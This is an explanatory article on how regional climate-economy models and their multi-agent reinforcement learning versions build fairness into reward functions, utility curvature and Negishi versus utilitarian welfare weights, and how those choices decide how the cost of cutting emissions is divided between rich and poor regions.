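# Fairness assumptions in simulated climate negotiations: how reward design divides the burden between rich and poor regions

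## Who should pay for cutting emissions, and how models simulate the bargaining

Burden sharing is how countries divide the costs of limiting climate change. Governments have negotiated over it since about 1990, and economists have built computer models of it for roughly as long. These integrated assessment models (IAMs) combine the economy, emissions, temperature and climate damage in one set of equations. Some treat the world as a single economy. Others divide it into regions, each representing a country or group of countries, so that researchers can compute how much each region would cut its emissions if it acted alone, joined an agreement, or followed the orders of a hypothetical world planner. In the newest versions, the regions learn by trial and error how to act and bargain.

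A regional model needs a formula for what counts as a good outcome, for one region or for all of them. Whoever writes that formula decides how much a dollar counts in a poor region and whether one region's loss matters to another. These are moral choices, although they look like any other parameter in the code, and they affect who pays for the mitigation the model computes.

### Free-riding

A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet by the same amount wherever someone emits it. A country that cuts its emissions therefore pays the full cost but receives only a small part of the benefit, because every country shares in the reduced warming. A government that looks only at its own costs and benefits will cut less than would be best for all governments together. It does better still if the others cut and it doesn't, which economists call free-riding.

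Moll-Elsborg, Lassen and Pereira (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation*, isolated the incentive to do less than others in a deliberately simple simulation of four identical regions between 2016 and 2085. A region's score is minus the sum of its climate damage and policy costs, so a score nearer to zero is better. When all four regions made the same effort, each scored −21.78. When one region reduced its mitigation effort and the other three kept theirs unchanged, its score improved to −21.69, the others fell to −21.87 each, and the group's total dropped from −87.12 to −87.32.

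The amounts are tiny and the units arbitrary, so only the signs and rough proportions mean much. Slacking did more harm when climate damage was set higher. The group as a whole lost 0.93 at the high setting, compared with 0.20 at the medium one. The temptation to slack remained at the high setting, where the slacker gained 0.29 while each of the others lost 0.41.

### Why countries dispute the division

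Countries differ in how much they have already emitted, how much they can afford to pay and how badly warming will hurt them, and each difference gives some of them an argument about who should pay. If all regions were identical, equal effort would be the obvious fair deal.

Governments were already considering all of these arguments when they adopted the United Nations climate convention in 1992. In its preamble, they noted that developed countries had produced the largest share of past and then-current emissions, that emissions per person in developing countries were still relatively low, and that the developing countries' share would grow as they met their social and development needs. They recognised small islands, low-lying coasts and areas prone to drought or flooding as particularly vulnerable. They also recognised the special difficulties of economies that depend on producing, using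 or exporting fossil fuels, which is another argument for leniency but has little to do with poverty or low responsibility for emissions.

The grounds for dividing the cost overlap a good deal, but not completely. Lang (2026), in *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World*, links unequal climate impacts, unequal responsibility for emissions and unequal capability to respond to global wealth inequality, and notes that climate change often hits poorer countries disproportionately hard. But a rich country that industrialised late has a high income and a short record of emissions, so it owes more if the cost is divided by ability to pay than if it is divided by past emissions. Researchers have turned these standards into explicit effort-sharing principles, which can assign the same country quite different shares of the cost.

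The region where emissions are cheapest to cut may have a weak duty to pay. A transfer, meaning a payment from one region to another, would let the cuts happen there while another region covers the cost. Without transfers, each region pays for its own cuts. Lang points out that the usual set-up of RICE, the best-known regional model, effectively rules transfers out, partly because its builders thought them politically unrealistic.

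### What the treaties commit governments to

In Article 3 of the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, the parties agreed to protect the climate on the basis of equity and in line with their "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities". Under this principle, every country has a duty, but the duties are unequal and depend partly on what each country is able to do. From this the parties concluded that developed countries should take the lead. They also promised full consideration to countries, especially developing ones, that would have to bear a "disproportionate or abnormal burden". In the same article, they asked for measures that bring global benefits at the lowest possible cost. Without transfers, this efficiency goal can conflict with the other principles.

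The Paris Agreement of 2015 keeps the phrase "common but differentiated responsibilities" and adds "in the light of different national circumstances". Each country writes its own pledge, which is supposed to reflect its "highest possible ambition". Developed countries should continue to lead by adopting economy-wide absolute reduction targets, while developing countries may move towards such targets over time and let their emissions peak later. The wording on money is firmer, stating that developed countries "shall provide financial resources" to help developing countries with both mitigation and adaptation. The committee that oversees compliance must work in a "non-adversarial and non-punitive" way. In *Ambition and Differentiation in the 2015 Paris Agreement*, the legal scholar Lavanya Rajamani describes the result as binding obligations of conduct combined with a nuanced differentiation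 between developed and developing countries. An obligation of conduct is a duty to prepare and pursue a plan, rather than to achieve a specific number.

Neither treaty contains a formula for quantifying equity, so anyone who models it has to supply one.

### Four models

The first model in this family is DICE, which the economist William Nordhaus published in 1992. It treats the world as one economy and weighs the cost of cutting emissions against the damage avoided. The US government has used it to estimate the social cost of carbon (the benefit to society of emitting a tonne less). The latest revision, in *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2024), raised that estimate considerably.

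Nordhaus and Yang (1996), in *A Regional Dynamic General-Equilibrium Model of Alternative Climate-Change Strategies*, built RICE, a model that divides the world into regions, to compare cooperation with each country acting alone. Cooperation produced much larger emission cuts, but they also found that high-income countries might be the major losers from it. This suggests one reason why countries might not sign a deal that is good for the world.

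RICE-N replaces the central calculation in RICE with regions that learn, and has them negotiate before making economic decisions in each five-year step. Its developers, Zhang, Williams and colleagues, report in *AI for Global Climate Cooperation* (2025) that two bargaining procedures both slowed warming with a minor drop in production, and spread the cost of emissions cuts more equitably than no negotiation did.

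*Exploring Equity of Climate Policies using Multi-Agent Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Biswas, Osika and colleagues, 2025) presents JUSTICE, which combines economic equations from a 57-region version of RICE with FAIR, a compact emulator of complex climate models. Twelve learning regions share a reward with two parts, one for a lower global temperature and one for higher world output.

### One time step

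The machinery inside these models is simpler than the names suggest. JUSTICE makes a good example because it moves forward one year at a time. In each year, for each region:

1. The region produces. A standard production function turns its capital, its labour force and its technology into gross output.
2. The region makes two choices. Its savings rate is the share of output it invests, and its mitigation rate is the share of its baseline emissions that it cuts. Both run from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.
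3. It emits. Emissions equal carbon intensity × gross output × (1 − mitigation rate), plus a fixed projection for farming, forestry and other land use.
4. It pays for the mitigation. For a mitigation rate m, the abatement cost is proportional to (a/2)m² + (b/5)m⁵, where a and b differ from region to region. Doubling m multiplies the first term by 4 and the second by 32, so the last cuts cost far more than the first.
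5. The planet warms. FAIR takes the previous year's emissions from all regions together and returns a global temperature, and a simple linear formula converts that into local warming for each region.
6. Warming destroys part of the region's output. A damage function gives the fraction lost at that local temperature.
7. The region divides what remains. Net output is gross output minus damage minus abatement cost. The saved part adds to next year's capital and the region consumes the rest.

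Suppose, with invented numbers, that a region produces 100, loses 3 to climate damage and spends 2 on abatement. It has 95 left, and if it saves a fifth, it invests 19 and consumes 76. If it stopped mitigating, it would have 97 this year. Its extra emissions would add to the world total and raise everybody's damage from next year onwards, its own by perhaps a few hundredths. The region would be free-riding, because it would keep the full 2 while sharing the added damage with every other region.

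These steps fix the consequences of any set of savings and mitigation rates. They leave open who picks the rates, and by what standard.

### A planner, or many agents

In the older approach, one imaginary planner sets the rates of all regions in all periods, searching for the combination with the highest global score, which is usually a weighted sum of the regions' welfare. Because the planner makes every choice, no region can free-ride or reject a plan that leaves it badly off. Fairness between regions therefore depends entirely on how the score is calculated, and Lang notes that the standard choice, Negishi weights, counts the welfare of richer regions more heavily.

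Models can instead let each region pursue its own interest. Nordhaus and Yang did this in 1996 by computing a noncooperative equilibrium, a set of choices from which no region can gain by changing its own choice alone. Newer models use multi-agent reinforcement learning instead of imposing an equilibrium. This method trains several agents at once by trial and error, with each adapting to the others.

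An agent is a region whose decisions an algorithm learns. Its policy is the rule, in practice a neural network, that turns what the agent observes (such as the global temperature and the other regions' latest mitigation rates) into an action. The term does not refer to government policy here. The reward is the number the agent receives after each step, and training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward over a whole run, with later rewards usually counting for somewhat less. An agent starts out acting more or less at random, and the algorithm repeatedly makes the actions that preceded high rewards more likely. One run from 2015 to 2300 takes 285 steps, and Biswas and colleagues trained for a million steps.

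An agent learns to maximize whatever its reward measures, which need not be its own region's interest. *Climate Surrogates for Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lassen, Agriesti and colleagues, 2025) defines each agent's reward as minus its own costs from climate damage, mitigation and prevention. The reward leaves out other regions' losses, so an agent has no incentive to avoid causing them unless they also raise its own costs. In JUSTICE, all twelve agents receive the same reward, which makes them closer to a committee carrying out a planner's wishes than to rival governments.

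The case for reinforcement learning is partly practical. Moll-Elsborg and colleagues argue that the classic game-theory version of the problem becomes too complex to solve once commitments build up over time and the climate responds with a delay. But Rawat (2026) notes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that learning, unlike the classical RICE solution, doesn't provide a certificate that the answer is optimal or results that stay the same whatever random numbers the computer starts from.

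That second loss is serious for questions of fairness. In the experiment with four identical regions, any sensible principle gives each region a quarter of the mitigation. When Moll-Elsborg and colleagues let the agents learn their own behaviour, without any enforcement of their promises, individual shares across three runs ranged from 13% to 46% at medium damage and from 1% to 59% at low damage. Because the regions were identical, differences between them cannot explain this spread. A lopsided burden in a simulation of rich and poor regions is therefore weak evidence about the reward design unless the same regions bear the largest shares across many repeated runs.

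### Where the fairness choices enter

Anyone who builds or uses such a model makes a choice about fairness in at least these places:

- The utility function, which sets how much an extra dollar of consumption is worth to a poor region relative to a rich one.
- The welfare weights, if a planner adds the regions together.
- Whether each agent has its own reward or all of them share one.
- The bargaining rules, which determine who can propose or refuse a deal and what breaking one costs.
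- The scores by which researchers call one outcome better, or "more equitable", than another.
- The choice of regions. JUSTICE can produce data for 57 of them but has only 12 agents, because training 57 would take too much computing and complicate the analysis.
- Whatever the model leaves out. JUSTICE starts in 2015, and its reward has no term for who emitted what before then.

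## How a region's own reward values consumption

In RICE-N, each region has its own reward, which depends on what its people consume. The formula gives an extra dollar more value in a poor region than in a rich one. This doesn't favour poor regions while each agent maximizes only its own reward, because nothing in the calculation compares one region's dollar with another's.

### The formula

Zhang, Pang and Qin (2023), in *Dynamic Grouping for Climate Change Negotiation*, criticised RICE-N's design and wrote out its reward for one five-year step:

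reward = L × [(C/L)^(1−α) − 1] / (1 − α)

L is the region's population and C is its total consumption, so C/L is consumption per person. The rest is a utility function, a formula that turns consumption per person into a measure of welfare. Alpha (α) sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. The "−1" makes the formula approach the natural logarithm of C/L as alpha approaches 1, where the formula would divide by zero. It doesn't affect any decision, because population follows a fixed path whatever the region does.

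Multiplying by the population, L, gives every resident the same weight. For a region that maximizes only its own reward, this mostly affects timing, because a given consumption per person counts for more in later years if the population grows.

Salesforce and MILA's *rice_helpers.py* (2022), which holds the model's equations, adds an extra 1 to consumption per person before raising it to the power. A comment in the code describes this as a "small number added to handle consumption blow-up". In the units usual for this family of models, the added 1 equals 1,000 dollars a year, which is not small for the poorest regions.

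To calculate C, the code takes the output a region has left after climate damage and abatement, then subtracts investment and exports to get domestic consumption. It combines this with imports in an Armington aggregate, a formula that treats goods from different regions as imperfect substitutes. With the function's default settings, the code takes the square root of domestic consumption and of each import, multiplies each root by a preference weight (0.5 for domestic goods), adds the results and squares the total. If a region imports nothing, its C is therefore only a quarter of its domestic consumption.

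Renting, Wozny and colleagues (2023), in *AI4GCC*, fixed all regions' actions and varied only the amount of trade. Every region's reward was higher with no trade than with maximum trade, by 1% to 2,322%, although one would expect such a formula to make trade attractive. They suggest this is probably because exports reduce domestic consumption and the imports don't make up for it. The "consumption" in the reward therefore differs from what people in the region would say they consume.

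A full run has 20 steps and covers a century. In *Exploring Global Climate Cooperation through AI*, Marjou, Braud and Fromentoux (2023) write a region's total as the plain sum of its 20 rewards. In training, the algorithm discounts later rewards by the same factor for every region. Using one factor amounts to assuming that poor regions are as patient as rich ones, which is a separate issue from the moral question of how much the future should count.

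Nothing that happens after the last step counts toward the reward. Renting and colleagues suspected that this weakened the incentive to mitigate, so they lengthened the run to 200 and then 300 years. Damage without mitigation rose from about 8.5% of output to 13% and then 22%, but the trained agents mitigated no more than before. Moll-Elsborg and colleagues reduce the effect of the cut-off by adding 15 more years of climate damage to the final reward. They also use no utility function, so a given loss counts the same for a rich region as for a poor one, but this makes no difference in their model because its four regions are identical.

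### An extra dollar in North and in South

Suppose two regions have equal populations, but North consumes 50,000 dollars per person and South consumes 5,000. Without the added 1 in the formula, marginal utility (the value of a little extra consumption) is (C/L)^(−α). An extra dollar is therefore worth (50,000/5,000)^α, or 10^α, times as much in South as in North.

| Alpha | Value of an extra dollar in South relative to North | The same with the 1,000 dollars that the code adds |
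|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 10 | 8.5 |
| 1.45 | 28 | 22 |
| 2 | 100 | 72 |

When economists use alpha to compare rich and poor people, they call it "inequality aversion". If alpha is 0, only the total number of dollars matters. If alpha is 2, a planner who added up the two regions' utilities would take up to 100 dollars from North to give South one dollar.

The right-hand column shows that adding 1,000 dollars to everyone's consumption, which is a programming fix, has a moral side effect because it makes the poor look less poor. The poorer the region, the larger the effect. Between North and a region at 500 dollars per person, the ratio at alpha 1 drops from 100 to 34.

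The reward function in the code takes alpha as an input and doesn't set its value. The 2016 version of DICE used 1.45. Marjou and colleagues published enough results to check roughly whether RICE-N uses a similar value, although the calculation here is inferred and not one they give. One of their 27 regions has about 166 million people. The model's production function, with the usual 0.3 for capital's share, gives that region an initial output of around 63,000 dollars per person. With negotiation, the region earned a total reward of 5.9, or about 1.8 per step once the population factor is divided out.

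If alpha is above 1, utility per person can never exceed 1/(α − 1), however rich people become, so a value of 1.8 rules out an alpha much above 1.6. An alpha of 1 would produce 1.8 only if the region's consumption counted as about 5,000 dollars per person. That is too low for a region that produces 63,000, saves little and exports almost nothing, even if the trade formula counts only a quarter of its consumption. So alpha probably lies between 1 and 1.6, which makes an extra dollar worth between 10 and 40 times as much in South as in North.

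### Smoothing without sharing

That ratio has no influence on North's agent, although it looks like a strong commitment to the poor. A change in South's consumption does not change North's reward, whatever the value of alpha.

Suppose North can spend 10 dollars per person on mitigation, which reduces damage by 2 dollars per person in North and 5 in South. For simplicity, all of this happens in the same step. North loses 8 dollars per person overall, so its agent declines at every alpha. A planner who adds the two regions' utilities also declines at alpha 0, because North's loss of 8 dollars is more than South's gain of 5. At alpha 0.5, South's 5 dollars are worth about 16 of North's, so the planner orders the mitigation. At alpha 2, they are worth 500. North's agent and the planner use the same utility formula, but they make opposite decisions at alpha 0.5 and 2 because only the planner counts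 South's gain.

Alpha leads a single agent to smooth its consumption over time. If South consumes 4,000 dollars per person in one period and 6,000 in the next, the last thousand dollars in the second period add less to its reward than another thousand would add in the first, so South would rather have 5,000 in both. At alpha 2 (again leaving out the added 1), it would accept a steady 4,800, giving up 400 dollars per person in total to avoid the swing.

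If a region expects to grow richer, a higher alpha gives the later benefits of mitigation less weight relative to its costs today. Damage and abatement both take a percentage of output, so it is easiest to compare percentage losses. At alpha 1, losing 1% of consumption lowers a region's reward by the same amount whether it is rich or poor. Suppose South expects to be four times richer in fifty years. Before any discounting, a 1% loss then would lower its reward by a quarter as much as a 1% loss today at alpha 2, but by twice as much at alpha 0.5.

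A high alpha therefore gives a fast-growing poor region less reason to mitigate. This could lighten its burden, but only because it expects to become rich, so an equally poor region that expects no growth would get no such relief.

Smoothing should also affect how much a region saves. In RICE-N, saving lowers a region's reward in the current step by reducing consumption, but it also adds to capital and so to later output. Zhang, Pang and Qin's criticism that saving only ever lowers the reward is therefore true within one step but not over a whole run. Still, the agents that Marjou and colleagues trained without negotiation saved only about 1% on average, so the later benefit evidently had little effect on how much they saved.

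### Why rescaling a separate reward changes nothing

Multiplying South's reward by 100 to make a simulation fairer has no strategic effect if South has its own reward. South's best response is the choice that gives it the highest reward, given what the other regions do, and that choice stays the same when the reward for every option is multiplied by 100. North's reward doesn't change, so its best response stays the same too. Since the best responses don't change, neither do the game's equilibria.

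This holds only if the multiplier is positive and constant. A factor that grew over time would make South more patient and alter its choices. Changing alpha isn't a rescaling either, because it changes how South compares its own good and bad years.

Weights start to matter when someone adds the rewards together. A planner that maximizes North's reward plus 100 times South's will give up as many as 100 units of North's reward to gain one unit of South's. Training agents on one common reward that contains such a sum would have the same effect. *How Cooperation and Competition Arise in Regional Climate Policies* (Chen and Shi, 2022) treats RICE as a dynamic game, in which today's choices change the conditions for tomorrow's, and studies it with and without cooperation. The welfare weights enter the cooperative solution, which sums welfare across regions.

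To make a region care about others while keeping its reward separate, a designer has to include the other regions' outcomes in that reward. Rogna and Vogt (2021) did this in RICE with a Fehr-Schmidt utility function, which lowers a region's utility when it has less than others and also when it has more. Under optimal cooperation, warming in the final year came to 2.1 °C, significantly below the result with standard utility. Stable coalitions also became easier to achieve, even when regions had only a very slight aversion to having more than others. But a little altruism in the reward doesn't replace a planner, because the coalitions that could sustain themselves remained far from keeping warming below 2 °C.

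### When all regions share a neural network

The argument about rescaling assumes that each agent finds its best response. Training only approximates that response, so the size of the rewards might still matter. In RICE-N's base code, the regions learn through one shared neural network. Marjou and colleagues mention that they want a framework in which each agent could have a policy specific to its region.

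The regions' total rewards without negotiation range from 0.7 to 22.6, a factor of about 32. When an action earns more than expected, a region with larger rewards can shift the shared network further than one with smaller rewards. If so, the network would learn the best actions more accurately for high-reward regions than for the others. Multiplying South's reward by 100 could then change South's behaviour, even though its best response stays the same.

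This is an inference from how such training generally works, and the effect may not be large. The algorithm usually subtracts an estimate of the expected reward, so the effect depends on how much a region's reward varies with its actions. Renting and colleagues found that rewards differ considerably between regions but are fairly stable within each one. A big enough network could also learn separate behaviour for each region, and scaling every region's rewards to a common range before training would remove most of the problem. However, Rawat warns that implementation details can determine whether reinforcement learning converges at all. A direct test would be to train the same 27 regions with and without reward scaling and compare their mitigation rates.

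Any such bias need not favour the rich. With alpha above 1, extra wealth adds little to utility per person, and population accounts for much of a region's total. In the run without negotiation, a region that began with 514 million people and very low output per person earned 9.7, while the much richer region of 166 million earned 6.0. The bias would affect how well each region pursues its own interest, which would still exclude other regions' consumption. Moll-Elsborg and colleagues avoid the issue by giving each agent a separate network.

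### Self-interest as a description of states

Giving each region a separate reward assumes that each is entitled to pursue its own consumption, starting from its current wealth. In RICE-N, by the same calculation as before, one region of 477 million people starts with an output of about 1,500 dollars per person, compared with 63,000 in the region of 166 million. The reward gives the poorer region no claim on the richer one, and how either became rich or poor does not affect it.

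The formula can be defended as a description of how states behave, not an ideal. Zhang and colleagues, who built RICE-N, set out to study regions with different incentives and no central authority over them. A modeller who made North generous from the start would assume away the free-riding that the simulation is meant to investigate. It is more informative to find out what selfish regions would agree to and then judge whether the result is fair.

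This is a good reason not to write a planner's morality into every agent. But it also means the formula should be judged against evidence about states, and by that standard it is fairly weak. Zhang, Pang and Qin object that all regions use the same utility function despite their different political systems, and that historical responsibility and cultural values also shape what governments want. A government may also care about an election, an industry or its reputation. The formula uses only average consumption, so it can give the same value to a region where a few people own nearly everything and one where everybody is moderately well off.

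The simulated agreements are also hard to explain as self-interest. When Marjou and colleagues switched on RICE-N's default negotiation, warming by the end of the century fell from 5.8 to 3.0 °C, but the regions' combined reward also fell, from 165.5 to 152.9. In their regional figures, no region gained and some lost about a fifth or more of their reward. They could not identify why the agents accepted this. Renting and colleagues point to the software, which forces regions to carry out the highest mitigation rate they have accepted. If that is right, the agents have selfish rewards but are not free to act on them, so the defence that the model describes self-interested states applies only to the rewards.

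## Weighting the welfare of rich and poor regions

A planner model has to compare a gain in one region with a loss in another, which agents with separate rewards never do. It does this with a social welfare function, a formula that combines the welfare of all regions into one score. For a world of two regions, North and South, the score in one period is

score = w_N × L_N × u(c_N) + w_S × L_S × u(c_S)

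where L is a region's population, c its consumption per person, u the utility function and w the welfare weight. The planner discounts the scores of later periods and adds them to today's.

Utilitarian weights are the same for every region, so each person's utility counts equally. Negishi weights are inversely proportional to the marginal utility of consumption, which makes them larger for richer regions. RICE uses Negishi weights, and Lang lists MERGE, REMIND and WITCH as other well-known regional models that do the same.

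### One policy, two verdicts

Suppose again that North consumes 50,000 dollars per person and South 5,000, with equal populations. Nordhaus and Yang gave RICE a logarithmic utility function (alpha equal to 1), for which marginal utility is 1/c. An extra dollar therefore adds 0.00002 to a Northerner's utility and 0.0002 to a Southerner's. The Negishi weights are the inverses of these numbers, 50,000 and 5,000, so North's weight is ten times South's.

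Now take a climate policy that costs each Northerner 100 dollars and saves each Southerner 50.

| | Change in utility per person | Counted with utilitarian weights (1 and 1) | Counted with Negishi weights (10 and 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | −100/50,000 = −0.002 | −0.002 | −0.020 |
| South | +50/5,000 = +0.010 | +0.010 | +0.010 |
| Total | | +0.008 | −0.010 |

The policy passes under utilitarian weights and fails under Negishi weights. For small changes like these, the change in the Negishi total is proportional to the sum of the dollar changes. North loses 100 and South gains 50, so the net loss is 50, which is divided by 5,000 to give a fall of 0.010 in the Negishi total.

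If the policy instead saved each Northerner 100 dollars and cost each Southerner 50, the Negishi planner would approve it and the utilitarian planner would refuse. One defence of the Negishi verdict is that the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. Stanton (2010), in *Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models*, cites the economist Amartya Sen's answer to this kind of argument. If the winners do compensate the losers, there is no need to test whether they could, and if they don't, it is unclear why the change counts as a social improvement.

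### What Negishi proved

Takashi Negishi's 1960 theorem, which was unrelated to climate policy, gave economists a simpler way to prove that a competitive equilibrium exists. In such an equilibrium, prices make supply match demand while everybody stays within their budget. Negishi showed that, under certain conditions, this equilibrium maximizes a weighted sum of people's utilities, with each person's weight inversely proportional to their marginal utility of income.

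Each person in a market spends money so that the last dollar adds the same utility whatever it buys. For a Southerner, the last dollar adds ten times as much utility as it does for a Northerner. If a planner multiplies the Northerner's utility by ten, the last dollar adds the same weighted utility for both, so moving goods from one to the other can't raise the weighted total. The planner's best plan is therefore the allocation the market would have produced.

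The right weights depend on what people consume in equilibrium, which isn't known in advance. Negishi's method, as Stanton describes it, is to guess the weights, calculate how far each person's spending is from their budget, adjust the weights to narrow those gaps, and repeat until the weights stop changing.

### Why RICE uses these weights

Nordhaus and Yang chose weights that reproduce the actual distribution of income, because they wanted to study what climate policy could add to the world economy as it was. They said they did so "not as a brief for the existing international distribution".

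With utilitarian weights and no limit on transfers, the planner would deal with global inequality first. It would transfer $22,500 from each Northerner to a Southerner, leaving everyone with $27,500. Stanton quotes other modellers who conceded that such transfers would greatly improve social welfare, but feared that climate change would be "drowned by the vastly larger problem of underdevelopment". Negishi weights remove the planner's reason to transfer money, because a dollar counts the same in either region.

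Nordhaus and Yang also wanted one carbon price everywhere. If cutting a tonne of emissions costs 80 dollars in one region and 20 in another, making the cut in the second region saves 60 dollars. When prices are equal, no such savings remain, so the world reaches its emissions total at the lowest cost in money.

With weights that stayed fixed over time, the "pure Negishi solution", Nordhaus and Yang's model produced unrealistically large flows of capital between regions. They therefore capped the flows, for instance by limiting a region's net foreign assets to a tenth of its output, but carbon prices were then no longer equal. To restore equality, they reset each region's weight in every period to the inverse of its marginal utility in that period, solved the model again, and repeated this until the weights stopped changing. They then held the weights constant when comparing policies.

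With logarithmic utility, each region's weight is proportional to its consumption per person at the time. If consumption per person doubles in North and quadruples in South over fifty years, the ratio of North's weight to South's falls from 10:1 to 5:1, so South's welfare counts for more as South gets richer relative to North.

### Two rules for the price of carbon

A region that faces a carbon price cuts its emissions until cutting one more tonne would cost more than the price, so the price equals the cost of the last tonne it cuts. Lang uses this equality to derive what each set of weights implies when regions can't make transfers.

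Suppose region i cuts one more tonne. It pays its carbon price, p_i. Every region j, including i itself, avoids damage worth d_j dollars. To turn these dollars into points on the planner's score, multiply each by the marginal utility and the welfare weight of the region where it falls. At the optimum, the cost of the last tonne equals its benefit:

w_i × u′(c_i) × p_i = the sum over all regions j of w_j × u′(c_j) × d_j

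Here u′ is marginal utility. With Negishi weights, w × u′ is the same for every region and cancels, leaving

p = the sum of d_j

This is one price for the whole world, equal to the damage that a tonne does everywhere, in plain dollars.

With utilitarian weights, every w is 1. Dividing both sides by u′(c_i) gives

p_i = the sum of [u′(c_j) / u′(c_i)] × d_j

Region i still pays for damage everywhere, but it counts a dollar of damage in a poorer region as more than a dollar of its own. With logarithmic utility, the ratio of marginal utilities is c_i/c_j, so the rule becomes

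p_i = c_i × the sum of (d_j / c_j)

The sum is the same for every region, so carbon prices are proportional to consumption per person.

For an invented example, let one more tonne do 20 dollars of damage in North and 30 in South. The Negishi price is 50 dollars in both regions. Under the utilitarian rule, North's price is 20 + 10 × 30 = 320 dollars, and South's is 20/10 + 30 = 32. (In a full model, the extra mitigation would reduce the damage from a further tonne, so the two prices would also change.)

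A difference of 288 dollars per tonne is wasteful in money terms. But if North cuts one tonne less and South one tonne more, North saves 320 dollars out of 50,000 and South pays 32 out of 5,000. Each amount is 0.64% of a person's consumption, so the swap leaves total utility unchanged. Lang calls such mitigation "welfare-cost-effective" because it achieves a given total reduction with the smallest loss of utility, and notes that it can be read as a form of equal burden sharing.

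Transfers make the swap attractive, because North could pay South 100 dollars to take over the tonne and both would gain. With unlimited transfers, the utilitarian planner would equalize consumption. The ratio of marginal utilities would then be 1, so the utilitarian rule would also produce one price. *Climate Change, Inequality and Optimal Climate Policy* (Bourany, 2025) likewise finds that the optimal carbon tax depends crucially on which redistribution tools are available.

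An outcome is on the Pareto frontier if no region's welfare can rise without another's falling. Lang shows that when transfers are impossible, every point on this frontier except the Negishi solution has different carbon prices in different regions. This weakens the common claim that efficiency requires a single carbon price, since a planner who picks the Negishi solution is choosing one of infinitely many efficient outcomes.

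Even if a treaty required a single price, the weights would affect its level. Each region has a price that it would most like the whole world to adopt. Lang finds that, under some simplifying assumptions, the Negishi price is an average of these preferred prices weighted by each region's wealth, while the utilitarian price is an average weighted approximately by population. In the example, North would have ten-elevenths of the weight in the Negishi average and about half in the utilitarian one.

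Utilitarian weights don't guarantee more mitigation in total. With separate prices, North cuts more than it would under Negishi weights and South cuts less. Lang proves that the total rises only if the ratio of South's marginal damage to North's, measured in utility, exceeds the ratio of the slope of North's marginal cost curve to the slope of South's. With the invented figures, South's damage is 15 times North's in utility, so the total rises unless North's curve is more than 15 times as steep as South's. Low prices in South could also attract polluting industry from North. Lang thinks border charges on carbon or binding emission targets could prevent this.

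### Are the weights only a way to find the market outcome?

The standard reply to critics of Negishi weights is that the weights are not judgments of anybody's worth. In *Integrated Economic and Climate Modeling*, Nordhaus (2011) says maximization in a model can be read positively, as a technique for simulating competitive markets, or normatively, as a way to rank policies by how much good they do. If the existing distribution of wealth is ethically unacceptable, he writes, the maximization is "purely algorithmic". The "dollar votes" in RICE reflect supply and demand and may not match any ethical norm.

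This reply partly answers Stanton's best-known objection, that these models treat human welfare as more valuable in richer regions. The formula does give North a weight of 10, but a modeller can use that weight to reproduce today's economy without believing that a Northerner matters ten times as much. Nordhaus compares his baseline, the projection without climate policy, to a marine biologist's study of what whales eat, which doesn't judge whether it is fair.

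The comparison fits the baseline better than the "optimal" run, because no existing market produces the optimal run's carbon price. Nordhaus put the actual world average at about 1 dollar per ton of carbon, while his optimal path reached 38 dollars in 2015. The optimal run describes an imaginary world in which governments have agreed to correct the climate problem completely and to leave the distribution of income alone. One can calculate what would happen in such a world, but it is hard to argue that choosing it as the benchmark is purely descriptive.

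Stanton also argues that the models are inconsistent. They treat a dollar as worth less to the rich when comparing a poorer present with a richer future, which reduces the value of preventing future damage, but they cancel that adjustment when comparing rich and poor regions in the same year. Both choices weaken the case for limiting warming, at least if poor regions suffer most from it.

A defender could answer that people do shift consumption over time by saving, whereas rich countries transfer little to poor ones, so a descriptive model should include the curvature of utility when comparing consumption over time and suppress it when comparing regions. Nordhaus does choose his discounting parameters to match observed returns on capital. But he also calls curvature a normative parameter and insists that it concerns the social valuation of inequality between generations. If so, it is hard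 to see why inequality between regions shouldn't count too.

Someone can consistently care more about inequality over time than about inequality between regions, or the reverse, so the two kinds of inequality aversion needn't have the same value. *Inequality and the Social Cost of Carbon* (Anthoff and Emmerling, 2019) separates them and recovers both the standard calculation and the equity-weighted one as special cases. Negishi weights in effect set aversion to inequality between regions to zero, and a modeller who gives advice on that basis should justify that choice.

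### Saving and patience

A more technical objection does greater damage to the reply, because it doesn't depend on anyone's ethics. It concerns the weights that Nordhaus and Yang reset in every period. Anthoff, Dennig and Emmerling (2021), in *On Differentiated Carbon Prices and Discount Rates*, show that a weight that changes over time also changes how patient a region is in the model. (An earlier version circulated as *A Note on Optima with Negishi Weights*, so Dennig and Emmerling's better-known objection to distorted saving is the same argument.)

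The rate of pure time preference is the rate at which a model discounts welfare merely because it comes later. With time-varying Negishi weights, a region's rate becomes approximately

the original rate + alpha × (average growth − the region's own growth)

where growth refers to consumption per person. Nordhaus and Yang started from 3% a year with alpha equal to 1. A region that grows one percentage point faster than average therefore behaves as if its rate were 2%, and one that grows a point slower as if it were 4%. The first saves more, and the model gives its future climate damage more weight, than its own preferences warrant. The abstract of the paper states the opposite direction, but the formula and the discussion in the text both give this one.

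The objection to these weights is that the solution no longer matches what the regions want, even though fast-growing poor regions might welcome the extra weight on their future damage. If the weights change how much people save, the solution is not the equilibrium of a market in which those people trade. Nordhaus and Yang acknowledged that their limits on capital flows might move the result away from the market equilibrium. The adjustment would be justified if patience differed between regions in exactly this pattern, but Anthoff and colleagues see no basis for assuming that it does just to make carbon prices equal. Weights that stay constant over time avoid the distortion.

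The argument also implies that a single carbon price is inefficient. A country can often choose whether to cut a tonne now or later. If its carbon price grows more slowly than its discount rate, it gains by postponing some cuts, and if the price grows faster, it gains by making them sooner. Each country's efficient price must therefore grow at that country's own discount rate. Since 1980, consumption per person has grown about 3 percentage points a year faster in India than in the United States. With alpha at 1.5, this implies that India's efficient carbon price grows about 4.5 points a year faster.

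Even if India's consumption grew only 1 percentage point a year faster than America's in future, its efficient carbon price would rise 1.5 points a year faster, which compounds to a factor of 2.1 over fifty years. For the two prices to be equal in 2070, India's price today would have to be less than half the American one. This assumes that the barriers to capital flows between the two countries persist. The utilitarian rule for carbon prices produces the same pattern because it ties each region's price to its consumption, so the price rises faster where consumption does.

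### When the optimum becomes advice

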